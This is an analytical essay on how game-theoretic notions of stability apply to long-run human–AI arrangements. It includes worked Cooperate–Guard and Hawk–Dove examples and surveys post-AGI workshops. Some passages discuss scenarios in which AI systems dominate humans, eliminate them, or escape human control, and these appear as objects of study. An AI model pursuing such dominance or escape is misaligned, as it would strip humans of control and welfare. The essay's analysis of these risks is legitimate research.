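# What "stable" should mean for long-run arrangements between humans and AI

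## What a claim of stability has to specify

People who study macrostrategy, the question of what most affects the long-run future of civilization, often ask whether an arrangement between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) would be stable. In everyday speech, this means that it would last. An arrangement is a lasting pattern of who controls, produces and receives what. For example, humans might keep AI systems under their command or trade with them, a single power might rule everyone, or people and machines might merge. Much of the vocabulary for judging such arrangements comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others choose. Game theorists have several exact definitions of stability, and an arrangement can meet one without meeting another.

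Writers have made confident claims about the stability of different human-AI arrangements. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that a relationship good for both humans and AI does not survive the growth of AI capability unless the AI stays aligned, in the paper's sense of giving weight to human welfare. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, think human control of increasingly autonomous AI turns into a contest that is "structurally unstable". In *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre predicts that people will lose control of AI on the present course, partly for reasons from game theory and evolutionary theory. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) offers a more hopeful theory, in which reciprocity strengthens coexistence and governance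 stabilizes it. Other writers hold that partnership is the only stable future.

Some people make such claims without using the word, and Mohseni collects several. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks there may still be well-paid jobs for most people even if AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to remain subservient because humans set its goals. The economist Robin Hanson relies on a law that all parties accept, under which humans could live on income from what they own. It is hard to tell how far these writers disagree, because each has in mind a different thing that should last and a different threat to it.

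A series of workshops on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria" took up this question. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work.) David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organized the first, held on 14 July 2025 alongside ICML, a machine-learning conference (Schaeffer 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). In their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they hoped for insight into "which positive equilibria are stable, if any". The call for applications to the second workshop, held in San Diego that December, was titled *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*. It assumed that people will be able to control or align advanced AI, and one of its questions was how to redistribute economic power in a way that is "politically stable".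 The third workshop met in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, opened with the question of what good stable states we might hope to reach.

After the first meeting, Duvenaud said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests still count after AGI (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). He also wished the organizers had pushed speakers toward "more precise hypotheses about the future, even implausible ones".

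One exchange from that day supports his point. The political scientist Morgan MacInnes, presenting joint work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition can push states to strip protections from their own citizens. According to Schaeffer's notes, the argument was that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions, and under sufficiently competitive conditions the ones that limit welfare can win. Schaeffer could not tell whether this was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. Liam Patell then replied with a model in which welfare survives under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. Both speakers can be right, because "sufficiently competitive" and "only two states" describe different situations. There is no single claim to dispute until someone specifies how many competitors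 there are and how intensely they compete.

### Games, populations and basins

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff for each player from every combination of strategies. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road can each keep left or keep right. If they choose the same side, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of, say, 1; otherwise they crash and each gets 0. An equilibrium (short for Nash equilibrium) is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This game has two obvious equilibria, both-left and both-right. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, counts rules of the road among conventions, patterns of behavior that are "customary, expected and self-enforcing".

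Real roads hold many drivers, so it is more useful to consider a population, a large group whose members repeatedly meet and play the game. The state of the population is the share of its members using each strategy. An adjustment rule describes how those shares change over time. Players might imitate others who do well, switch to the best reply to what they see around them, or, in biology, leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) stresses that the "evolution" need not be biological and can be a change in beliefs and norms.

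A mutation is any change in behavior that the adjustment rule does not produce, such as an error, an experiment or, for an AI system, a rewritten instruction. The basin of attraction of a state is the set of starting points from which the adjustment rule leads to it. If drivers switch to whichever side gives them the better result, a population with more than half its drivers on the right ends up entirely on the right, and one with fewer than half ends up entirely on the left. The organizers of the first workshop had this idea in mind when they asked, in *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, whether future civilizations have several "qualitatively different basins of attraction".

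### The five parts of the claim

Ecologists have had the same trouble with the word. In *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, Grimm and Wissel (1997) reviewed 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts and judged the term on its own "so ambiguous as to be useless". They wanted ecologists to say whether a system stays essentially unchanged, returns after a temporary disturbance, or merely persists. They also wanted them to specify the variable of interest, the level of description, the reference state, the disturbance, and the scales in space and time. They warned against concluding that a whole system is stable because one property is stable in one situation.

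Players in a game respond to one another, which ecological variables need not do, so the list for human–AI arrangements looks slightly different. Anyone who calls an arrangement stable should name:

1. the state, or set of states, that lasts;
2. the disturbances it withstands;
3. the adjustment rule that operates after a disturbance;
4. the time horizon;
5. what stays fixed in the meantime.

The driving convention shows that changing any one of these can change whether an arrangement counts as stable. Suppose a country that drives on the right moves all its traffic to the left overnight. Its people no longer drive on the right, but they still all drive on the same side. Both descriptions fitted the country the day before, so whether its convention was stable depends on which one the speaker meant. Talk about human–AI futures is ambiguous in the same way. Mohseni counts a relationship as mutualism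 only while both sides do better than they would without each other, and for humans the comparison is with life before AI. If peaceful trade leaves humans slightly poorer than that, it is no longer mutualism, even if it continues forever. Someone who cares only whether the trade continues would still call it stable.

A claim of stability has to specify how large a disturbance the arrangement can withstand. If a tourist drives on the left in a country that drives on the right, she soon meets oncoming cars and moves over, and the convention survives. If more than half of all drivers switched sides at once, the same pressure would make the rest follow. Governments can arrange such a switch, as Sweden did in 1967 when it moved its traffic from left to right. Large simultaneous changes are common in software, since one update can alter every copy of a model.

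The response to the disturbance matters just as much. If drivers choose whichever side most others use, a one-percent minority on the left disappears. But if each driver copies another driver picked at random, the minority's expected share stays at one percent, and whether it dies out or takes over depends only on chance. Some definitions of stability leave out the process of change, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they fit imperfectly with the results of models that specify it. This could matter for *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), whose model of the two populations generally lets AI behavior jump straight to the type that grows best in the current state. The paper cautions that real adjustment takes time, particularly when the favored type starts out rare, and that such delays may influence the outcome when other conditions are also changing.

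A claim of stability has to specify a time horizon. If a shock big enough to flip the driving convention has a one in a thousand chance of arriving in any given year, the convention has about a 99 percent chance of lasting ten years and about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand. That may be stable enough for someone planning a road but not for someone planning a civilization. Driving conventions have changed over long periods, and Young uses their history in Europe to illustrate how conventions form and are replaced. Some human institutions have lasted for many centuries, but that does not prove they will last forever. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point about AI that successful tests over a finite range are evidence within that range but do not prove permanent stability.

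The discussion so far has assumed that driving on the wrong side leaves a driver worse off. If every car had a computer that steered safely around traffic on either side, a driver in the minority would lose nothing, and the convention would no longer be enforced even though no one had disturbed it. In an article on social norms, Young allows that such shifts can start from a change in objective circumstances as well as a change in expectations. The circumstances a claim of stability assumes are probably the part that matters most for AI, because few people expect AI's abilities to stay the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that stability within a fixed game does not establish robustness when the game changes, and that a human–AI system may be fragile if it works only under its initial incentives, capabilities and institutions.

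Mohseni defines two senses of stability. In the first, mutualism persists if the relationship remains good for both sides at every point on a path of rising AI capability, even though the game changes along the way. In the second, a population of aligned AI systems is evolutionarily stable if less aligned variants cannot invade it while they are rare. The second sense covers the appearance of a few variants but not rising capability, so a population that resists such variants today may not be stable once its systems become more capable.

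### The Cooperate–Guard game

Driving is too easy a case for most purposes, because both equilibria are equally good and no one has reason to fear the other player. A slightly different game adds a reason for fear and keeps the arithmetic simple. Each player either cooperates by dealing openly with the other, or guards by spending on protection and dealing with no one. The table gives the payoff to the player whose strategy is on the left.

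| | The other cooperates | The other guards |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Guard | 3 | 3 |

Let *p* be the share of others who cooperate. A Cooperator expects 5*p* and a Guard always gets 3, so cooperating does better when 5*p* > 3, or when more than 60 percent of the others cooperate. All-Cooperate and all-Guard are both equilibria, since a player who switches alone drops from 5 to 3 in the first and from 3 to 0 in the second. If the adjustment rule moves players toward whichever strategy currently has the higher payoff, all-Cooperate's basin is the top 40 percent of the range of *p* and all-Guard's is the bottom 60 percent. Guard is also risk-dominant, meaning it is the better reply when the other player is equally likely to do either thing, since cooperating then averages only 2.5.

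This report applies each of the following tests of stability first to a version of the stag hunt. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) traces the game to a story in Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Skyrms assigns a value of 4 to a shared stag, 3 to a hare and 0 to hunting stag alone, so hunting stag is worth the risk only if more than 75 percent of the other hunters are reliable.

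A prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt when it is repeated. In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Skyrms lets the game continue after each round with probability 0.6 and allows two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then retaliate. Against a retaliator, a player now expects 7.5 from retaliating and 7 from always defecting, while against a defector the expected payoffs are 4 and 5. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium alongside mutual defection, as in a stag hunt.

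The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig has proposed this kind of game for humans and AGI, in a period when each side could eliminate the other. Mossakowski and Grass, who report the proposal, find it too static because it leaves only "attack" and "surrender" as options, gives each player a single turn, and overlooks what humans could do to show that they are willing to cooperate. This criticism seems fair if the game is meant as a forecast. The Cooperate–Guard game has a more modest purpose: it is meant to be small enough that anyone can work out what counts as stable under each notion of stability and see where the results differ. It does allow repeated play, and its players can be people, companies or AI agents.

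### Stable, good and likely to arise

The Berkeley workshop's question about good stable states that we might hope to reach combines three questions: whether a state is good, whether it is stable, and whether we can hope to reach it. In the Cooperate–Guard game, all-Guard gives everyone 3 when everyone could have 5, yet it persists because no one can do better by lowering their guard alone. Human extinction would be even worse, and it would be permanent. Showing that an arrangement is stable is therefore not enough to recommend it, and a bad arrangement is more alarming if it is stable.

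An arrangement can also be good and stable but never come about. Skyrms asks how a population of hare hunters could become a population of stag hunters if behavior with higher payoffs spreads, and answers that "you can't". When nearly everyone hunts hare, hunting hare has the highest payoff, so the population returns to all-hare. Similarly, a Cooperate–Guard population that starts with half its members cooperating moves to all-Guard, although all-Cooperate would have been stable if the population had reached it.

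The size of a basin gives some indication of what people will do when they have no history to go on. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) uses a stag hunt in which hare pays a sure amount *K*, and stag is the better choice for a fraction (70 − *K*)/60 of the possible beliefs about the other player. The fraction is one quarter when *K* is 55, as in an earlier experiment by Duffy and Feltovich, and would be one half if *K* were 40. The paper cites evidence that people choose stag more often as this fraction grows. The corresponding fraction for Cooperate is two fifths, so cooperation is risky but not hopeless. Skyrms points to experiments in which people hunted stag even when that was risky.

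## Recovering from one small disturbance

The mildest test of an arrangement is a single small disturbance, in which a few members of a population change their behavior and nothing else goes wrong afterward. The best-known definitions of stability in evolutionary game theory concern this case. They differ on how fully the population must recover and which changes of behavior count.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

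Let *u*(*s*, *t*) be the payoff to a player who uses strategy *s* against someone who uses *t*. An equilibrium is strict if anyone who deviates alone does worse. Both pure states of the Cooperate–Guard game are strict equilibria, because a player who switches alone gets a lower payoff.

A very small disturbance can upset an equilibrium that is not strict. *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* (Huttegger and Zollman, 2013) illustrates this with a game in which two players get 1 each if both choose B and 0 otherwise. If everyone chooses A, a player who switches alone to B still gets 0, so all-A is an equilibrium. But selection does not remove the B-player, and as soon as two B-players meet, they earn more than anyone else and B spreads.

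But requiring strict equilibria would exclude too much. In the Hawk–Dove game, two players contest a prize, here worth 2. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove retreats if the other player fights. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or to be injured, which has a payoff of −4, so each expects (2 − 4)/2 = −1. Two Doves share the prize. The table gives the payoff to the player on the left.

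| | The other plays Hawk | The other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

When half the population are Hawks, Hawks and Doves both have an expected payoff of 0.5. A mutant who randomizes between the two strategies does equally well, so the half-and-half mixture is an equilibrium but not a strict one. The mixture still recovers from disturbances. If Hawks become more common, they meet each other more often and do worse than Doves, and if Doves become more common, Hawks do better.

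In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a definition that covers such cases. A strategy *s*\* is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every other strategy *s*:

1. *u*(*s*\*, *s*\*) ≥ *u*(*s*, *s*\*);
2. if these two payoffs are equal, then *u*(*s*\*, *s*) > *u*(*s*, *s*).

The first condition makes *s*\* an equilibrium. While mutants are rare, nearly every meeting is with a player of *s*\*, so a mutant who does worse in those meetings dies out. The second condition matters only when the mutant ties in those meetings. The incumbents must then do better against mutants than mutants do against each other. The Hawk–Dove mixture qualifies because it earns −0.5 against a Hawk, where another Hawk would earn −1, and 1.5 against a Dove, where another Dove would earn 1. Mohseni asks for this kind of stability in a population of aligned AI systems.

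A weaker notion, neutral stability, replaces ">" with "≥" in the second condition. *The Limits of ESS Methodology* (Huttegger and Zollman, 2010) explains that no mutant can then take over, although one may persist alongside the incumbents. A mutant can easily persist when its strategy differs from the incumbents' only in situations that never arise. For example, if no one in a population of AI agents ever breaks a norm, agents that would punish a violation earn the same as agents that would let it pass, so selection does not keep the punishers common.

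### Staying near and returning

The definition of an ESS involves no adjustment rule. To find out what a population does after a disturbance, one has to choose a rule, and the most common choice is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy *i*, *f*ᵢ is the average payoff of those players, and *f̄* is the average payoff of the whole population. If a strategy earns 0.1 more than average, its share grows at a rate of 10 percent per unit of time. The equation can describe reproduction, but *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund 2003) shows that it also follows from a simple kind of imitation. Players occasionally compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen player. If the other player is doing better, they copy that player's strategy with a probability proportional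 to the difference in payoff. Companies that copy the design of a competitor's more profitable AI agents might behave roughly like this.

Once there is a rule, mathematicians distinguish two kinds of stability. A state is Lyapunov stable if a population that starts close enough to it always stays close. A state is asymptotically stable if, in addition, a population that starts close enough eventually returns to it. In rock–paper–scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the state of equal thirds is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. If the population starts slightly away from equal thirds, the shares circle around it forever, staying close but never returning.

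Under replicator dynamics, every strict equilibrium is an ESS, every ESS is asymptotically stable, every asymptotically stable state is by definition Lyapunov stable, and every Lyapunov stable state is an equilibrium. Neutral stability also implies Lyapunov stability. None of these implications holds in reverse.

The difference between an ESS and an asymptotically stable state is the least obvious. In the following game, each of the three strategies beats one of the others, as in rock–paper–scissors, but the stakes are unequal.

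| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Z | −1 | 3 | 0 |

When half the population plays X and a quarter each play Y and Z, all three types earn 0.25, so their shares stop changing. Zeeman proved, as Hofbauer and Sigmund report, that in games with this cyclic structure and zeros on the diagonal, such a state is asymptotically stable whenever its average payoff is positive, as it is here. The population therefore returns to these shares after a shock pushes it away from them.

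Yet the mixture is not an ESS. Mutants who each play X three quarters of the time and Z the rest earn 1/4 against the incumbent mixture, the same as the mixture earns against itself. Against one another they earn 3/8, while the incumbent mixture earns only 5/16 against them, so the second condition fails.

The results differ because they allow for different mutants. The replicator equation above tracks players who always play X, Y or Z, while an ESS must also resist players who randomize. If every incumbent randomized in the proportions one half, one quarter and one quarter, the mutants would slowly increase and eventually take over. So even if a balance among three known types of AI agent restores itself, it might not survive a new design that combines two of them.

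### Both Cooperate and Guard pass

Let *p* again be the share of Cooperators. In the Cooperate–Guard game the replicator equation becomes

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(5*p* − 3).

The right-hand side changes sign at *p* = 0.6, the share above which cooperating does better than guarding. All-Cooperate and all-Guard are both asymptotically stable because both are strict equilibria. The state with exactly 60 percent Cooperators is also an equilibrium, but any small disturbance moves the population away from it, toward all-Cooperate if the share rises and toward all-Guard if it falls.

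A small minority of Guards among Cooperators shrinks at a rate of 2 per unit of time, and a small minority of Cooperators among Guards shrinks at a rate of 3, so all-Guard recovers faster. Because its basin is larger, it also has a higher invasion barrier, the share of mutants a state can absorb before they start to spread. But an ESS only needs an invasion barrier above zero, so a state that one mutant in a million could overturn would qualify, just as all-Cooperate and all-Guard do.

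So the test cannot rank the two states. For AI agents that all receive the same software updates, how large the barrier is probably matters more than whether there is one. Small disturbances that keep arriving, even rarely, can also eventually add up to a large one.

### Two populations instead of one

Everything so far assumes a single population, in which anyone might copy anyone else and no one's behavior depends on who they are. Humans and AI systems do not fit that description, because a human who sees that AIs do well by fighting cannot become an AI, and each side can tell which kind of player it faces. A behavior therefore spreads within each group when it works for that group against the other.

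This difference removes a class of stable states. In 1980 the economist Reinhard Selten considered games in which chance assigns players distinct roles, such as owner and intruder, and a strategy specifies what to do in each role. He proved that a strategy in such a game is an ESS only if it amounts to a strict equilibrium between the roles, so no mixed strategy can be an ESS.

The reason is the second of Maynard Smith and Price's conditions, which eliminates a mutant that ties with the incumbents only if mutants do worse against each other than incumbents do against them. Suppose that humans in some mixture do equally well by fighting or yielding, given what AIs currently do. A mutant that changes only its behavior in the human role then ties with the incumbents. When two of these mutants meet, one is in the AI role, where it behaves like any other AI, so the mutant in the human role ties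 again and isn't eliminated.

The result does not depend on assuming that a human could be assigned the role of an AI. Consider two separate populations, each of which follows its own replicator equation and plays only against the other. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that, up to a change of speed, the motion in the interior of the space of possible states preserves volume. A region of starting points around a mixture therefore cannot shrink to a single point, so the populations cannot return to the mixture from every nearby starting point. Only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable. Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, compare several ways to extend the ESS to two roles. Some require incumbents to beat mutants in both roles, some in total, and some in at least one role. These definitions classify weaker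 equilibria differently, but strict equilibria satisfy all of them.

Cooperate–Guard comes through this change unharmed. If one population is human and the other AI, both-Cooperate and both-Guard are still strict, so both remain stable. Hawk–Dove does not. Let *h* be the share of Hawks among humans and *a* the share among AIs. Then

d*h*/d*t* = *h*(1 − *h*)(1 − 2*a*)

d*a*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *a*)(1 − 2*h*).

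Both expressions are zero when half of the humans and half of the AIs are Hawks. Suppose that 51 percent of humans are Hawks and 49 percent of AIs are. Humans face slightly fewer Hawks than Doves, so fighting does better than yielding and human Hawks increase. AIs face slightly more Hawks than Doves, so yielding does better and AI Hawks decrease. The gap widens until all humans fight and all AIs yield. If the AIs had started with a slightly larger share of Hawks than the humans, the outcome would have been the reverse.

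Mathematicians call the mixture a saddle point, because the populations approach it from some directions and leave it in others. If both populations have exactly 51 percent Hawks, they return to half and half. If they differ even slightly, they end up at one of the two unequal outcomes, where the side that fights gets 2 and the side that yields gets 0. The average there is 1, compared with 0.5 in the mixture, because no one gets hurt.

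People in a laboratory behaved much like this. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, ran eight sessions, most with 12 participants, who could switch between the two strategies at any moment during two-minute periods. In half the periods everyone played against everyone else, and in the other half each person played only against members of the other group. No one knew which setup was in use. With the experiment's prize of 12 and cost of 18, theory predicts that two thirds of a single population will play Hawk, and the participants reached that level within seconds. When they played as two populations, the groups separated, and by the end of a period their shares of Hawks differed by about 60 percentage points. The difference in the single population was 23 points, about what chance alone would produce.

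The separation was incomplete. In a typical session, one person in the aggressive group and one or two in the yielding group still did the opposite of the rest. An earlier experiment by Friedman, with only 10 to 16 rounds, found little separation. The two populations stayed near the even mixture in 81 percent of cases and came within one player of an unequal outcome in 14 percent. Oprea and colleagues suspect that a limited number of rounds doesn't allow enough time for the predicted long-run outcome to emerge.

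The main theoretical objection, made in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021), is that participants in such experiments could see exactly what each strategy was earning, whereas people who buy and sell houses, for example, see only a few past deals. If newcomers decide from a small sample, the two populations can settle into a mixture after all, with Hawks on both sides and frequent failed bargains. Roughly, this happens from nearly any starting point if enough players rely on small samples, some rely on moderately larger ones, and the ratio of prize to cost is not too close to one half. In the example here, a prize of 2 and a cost of 4 give a ratio of exactly one half, so a mixture can't arise this way, though it could with a much larger or smaller prize.

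### A forecast of balance

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, use the Hawk–Dove game to forecast relations between humans and AI. It is one of three models they examine from a list of thirteen in evolutionary game theory. They conclude that a mixture of cooperation and competition will probably emerge, with "neither complete technological dominance nor rejection". If AI systems pursue their goals without restraint, humans may respond by regulating or disconnecting them. If both sides hold back, they can develop together.

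The argument is verbal, with no payoffs or adjustment rule. Its conclusion fits the one-population game, in which the mixture is stable. But humans and AI are two populations, and under replicator dynamics the same payoffs lead one side to take the prize and the other to give way. Which side dominates depends on small differences in how aggressive each was initially. The paper's discussion of another model, the war of attrition, does allow for "asymmetric equilibria", which is closer to what Hawk–Dove implies here.

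The forecast can still hold if samples are small and the payoffs are suitable, or if contests also take place within each group. Suppose humans also compete with humans and AIs with AIs, for the same prize and at the same cost, and take the earlier case of 51 percent Hawks among humans and 49 percent among AIs. If each group meets its own kind more often than the other, slightly more than half of humans' opponents are Hawks, so yielding gives humans a higher payoff. Slightly fewer than half of AIs' opponents are Hawks, so fighting gives AIs a higher payoff, and the gap closes. The even mixture is stable as long as more than half of each side's contests are with its own kind.

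Someone who forecasts a balance would therefore have to say how often humans and AIs contend with each other and what each can observe. Even then, the balance would be unattractive, because in the example a quarter of all contests end in a fight and both sides earn half of what they would if everyone yielded.

### Stable states that populations rarely reach

Biologists have used the ESS for decades, and some philosophers think they have relied on it too heavily. Huttegger and Zollman accept the definition but object to "ESS methodology", their name for the habit of describing a situation as a game, finding its ESSs, and treating those as the possible outcomes of evolution.

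Their main example is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith devised to explain honest begging. A child is either needy or healthy and can send a costly signal to its parent, who then decides whether to give it food. Both kinds of child want the food, but the parent would rather feed only a needy one. If the signal costs enough, only needy children find it worth sending. For suitable costs, honest signaling is the game's only ESS.

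Populations often do not end up at the honest signaling ESS. Under replicator dynamics, Huttegger and Zollman found cases in which fewer than 20 percent of starting populations arrived at honest signaling. More arrived at states in which children never signal and the parent either always gives or never gives. These states are Lyapunov stable but are not ESSs, because when no child signals, parents who would respond to a signal behave the same as parents who would ignore it. When signaling reduces a child's fitness somewhat less, there is no honest ESS, and a search only for ESSs would miss a Lyapunov stable state in which some healthy children also beg and the parent sometimes refuses.

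Even players who want exactly the same thing can fail to reach a good state. In a simpler signaling game with no conflict of interest and three equally likely situations to report, about 5 percent of starting populations settle on signals that don't distinguish all three situations. Skyrms's point that hare hunters do not turn into stag hunters is a starker example of the same problem. The problem is less serious when someone can choose the starting point, as Sweden's government did with its roads. A state that would almost never evolve may still be worth setting up if it persists afterward.

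Other definitions besides the ESS have this kind of trouble. Mohseni (2019), in *The Limitations of Equilibrium Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, notes that critics had relied on an undefined idea of "evolutionary significance", the property that makes a state matter as an outcome. Mohseni defines it explicitly and uses the definition to compare the proposed equilibrium concepts. Even under replicator dynamics, with asymptotic stability as the standard, each concept either misses some significant states or includes some insignificant ones, and most do both.

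*Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives simple examples of each error. Plain equilibrium admits unstable states like all-A, which a single pair of B-players can undo. Strict equilibrium leaves out the stable mixture that the population approaches in one-population Hawk–Dove. Every ESS is asymptotically stable, but the ESS condition leaves out some asymptotically stable states, as in the game with X, Y and Z.

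The best defense of these static tests is that they require little information. Huttegger and Zollman grant that a biologist can look for an ESS without knowing how often mutations occur, how large the population is or who meets whom, and they consider such concepts indispensable as a first step. The results also apply to many adjustment rules besides the replicator equation, as long as strategies with higher payoffs grow faster. This helps with questions about the far future, since no one knows how advanced AI systems will revise their behavior.

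Another defense, raised in the discussion under the LessWrong post, is that the failures concern players who imitate or adapt blindly, so they do not prove that highly rational players would miss an equilibrium. Such players can sometimes deduce one from what they know about each other. If AI systems become very good at reasoning about one another, static analysis might describe them better than it describes lizards. In Cooperate–Guard, though, they would still need a way to settle on one of the two equilibria.

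Static tests are probably most useful for ruling arrangements out. Under replicator dynamics and similar rules, every stable state is an equilibrium, so an arrangement will not last under them if one side could gain by abandoning it unilaterally. But when players learn from small samples, the populations can settle into a mixture that is not an equilibrium, because the players never see enough to notice what they could gain by switching.

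## Surviving repeated rare disturbances

All-Cooperate recovers from any single shock that turns fewer than about 40 percent of its members into Guards. But people keep making occasional mistakes or experimenting. The population usually recovers from one of these changes before many others occur. Very rarely, they occur faster than it can recover. In a finite population, a long enough run of them can push it out of any basin of attraction, though a wider basin makes such a run rarer.

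No equilibrium is permanent under disturbances of this kind, so we have to ask how much time the population spends in each. Dean Foster and Peyton Young took this approach in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990). They argued that the ESS does not capture long-run stability under random effects, and defined a notion of stability that differs from both the ESS and the attractors of a dynamical system.

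### The long-run share of time

The construction starts with a finite population and an adjustment rule. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993), strategies gain or lose players according to their current success. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players choose the best reply to the part of past play they know about. Under either rule, a population that has reached all-Cooperate or all-Guard stays there as long as nobody errs.

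Each choice now goes wrong with a small probability ε, the mutation rate. The population can therefore get from any state to any other, if only through an unlikely series of mistakes. This gives it a single stationary distribution, which is the share of time it spends in each state over the very long run, wherever it starts. These shares are also the chances of finding the population in each state at a date far in the future, at least in models where players revise their choices at random moments.

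Finally, as ε shrinks toward zero, most states' share of the stationary distribution also falls to zero. The states that keep a positive share are stochastically stable. Young found that when mutations are very rare but never stop, a population typically plays one coordination equilibrium almost all of the time. With no mutations at all, it would instead stay in whichever equilibrium it reached first.

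### Counting mutations

Suppose 100 players of the Cooperate–Guard game each choose the best reply to the other 99. Cooperating does better only if more than 60 percent of the others cooperate, which means at least 60 players.

If 39 players in an all-Cooperate population switch to Guard by mistake, each remaining Cooperator still sees 60 others cooperating, so the Cooperators stay and the mistaken players switch back. With 40 mistakes, each remaining Cooperator sees only 59 others cooperating and would rather guard, so the population can move to all-Guard. Starting from all-Guard, at least 60 players must switch to Cooperate by mistake before the remaining Guards would want to follow.

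If mistakes are independent, the probability of 40 close together is on the order of ε⁴⁰, and the probability of 60 is on the order of ε⁶⁰. As ε shrinks, the second becomes negligible compared with the first, so the population leaves all-Cooperate far more often than it leaves all-Guard. All-Guard is therefore the only stochastically stable state, even though everyone gets 3 in it instead of the 5 they would get in all-Cooperate.

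The arithmetic becomes exact if one player at a time reconsiders and picks the worse reply with probability ε. The number of Cooperators then changes by at most one per step, and in the long run it rises from any number to the next as often as it falls back. On the path from all-Guard to all-Cooperate, the first 60 steps go against the better reply, and each makes the next state less common by a factor of ε/(1 − ε). The last 40 steps go with the better reply, and each makes the next state more common by the inverse factor. (The number of players available to switch also matters at each step, but these effects cancel over the whole path.) The result is

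time in all-Cooperate / time in all-Guard = (ε/(1 − ε))⁶⁰⁻⁴⁰ = (ε/(1 − ε))²⁰.

With a mistake rate of 1 percent, the population spends about 10⁴⁰ times as long in all-Guard as in all-Cooperate. With only 10 players, moving from all-Cooperate to all-Guard takes 4 mistakes and moving back takes 6, so the ratio falls to about 9,800.

Both 1993 papers found that in games like this one, with two strategies and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant strategy wins. Its basin is wider, so reaching it takes fewer mistakes than leaving it. Higher payoffs help an equilibrium only by widening its basin. For all-Cooperate to win here, the payoff from mutual cooperation would have to exceed 6, which is twice the payoff from guarding.

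The exponents of 40 and 60 apply only if players make mistakes independently, and AI agents often would not. Suppose the 100 players are AI agents split evenly across five models, and a faulty update changes every agent on a model. It would then take only two faulty updates to move the population out of all-Cooperate and three to move it out of all-Guard. If each fault has a probability of 1 percent, all-Guard's advantage drops from a factor of 10⁴⁰ to roughly 100. Counting mutations in AI systems therefore means counting independent causes of change, and there may be far fewer of these than agents.

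### When there are more than two equilibria

A population with several equilibria can move from one to another by way of a third. Suppose AI agents could settle on any of three message formats, and switching between them takes the following numbers of mistakes.

| From | To Red | To Green | To Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 7 |
| Green | 3 | – | 4 |
| Blue | 8 | 2 | – |

Young's method compares sets of arrows between formats. A set for a given format has one arrow out of every other format, and following the arrows always leads to that format. The set's total is the number of mistakes its arrows require. The smallest total for Red is 5, using the arrows from Blue to Green and from Green to Red. The smallest totals for Green and Blue are 7 and 9. Red's is the lowest, so Red is the stochastically stable format.

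In 2000 the economist Glenn Ellison published a shortcut that avoids comparing every set of routes. The radius of an equilibrium is the smallest number of mutations that can take the population out of its basin. Its coradius is the number needed to reach it from the least favorable starting point. If an equilibrium's radius is larger than its coradius, it is the only stochastically stable one. All-Guard has a radius of 60 and a coradius of 40, so it meets this condition.

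Passing the basic test is sufficient for an arrangement to win, but not necessary. Red's radius and coradius are both 5, since the route from Blue with the fewest mistakes takes 2 to reach Green and 3 more to reach Red. Because the radius doesn't exceed the coradius, the test is inconclusive, even though Red wins.

In Ellison's refined version, those five mistakes need not happen together. Once the population has reached Green, it can stay there until three more mistakes coincide. The refined test therefore subtracts Green's radius, 3, from the number of mistakes the journey takes, which reduces Red's coradius to 3, so Red passes. This probably matters for human–AI arrangements too, because one that could withstand any direct jump to a particular alternative might still give way to it in stages if there is a stable stopping point between them.

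### Mistakes that depend on their cost

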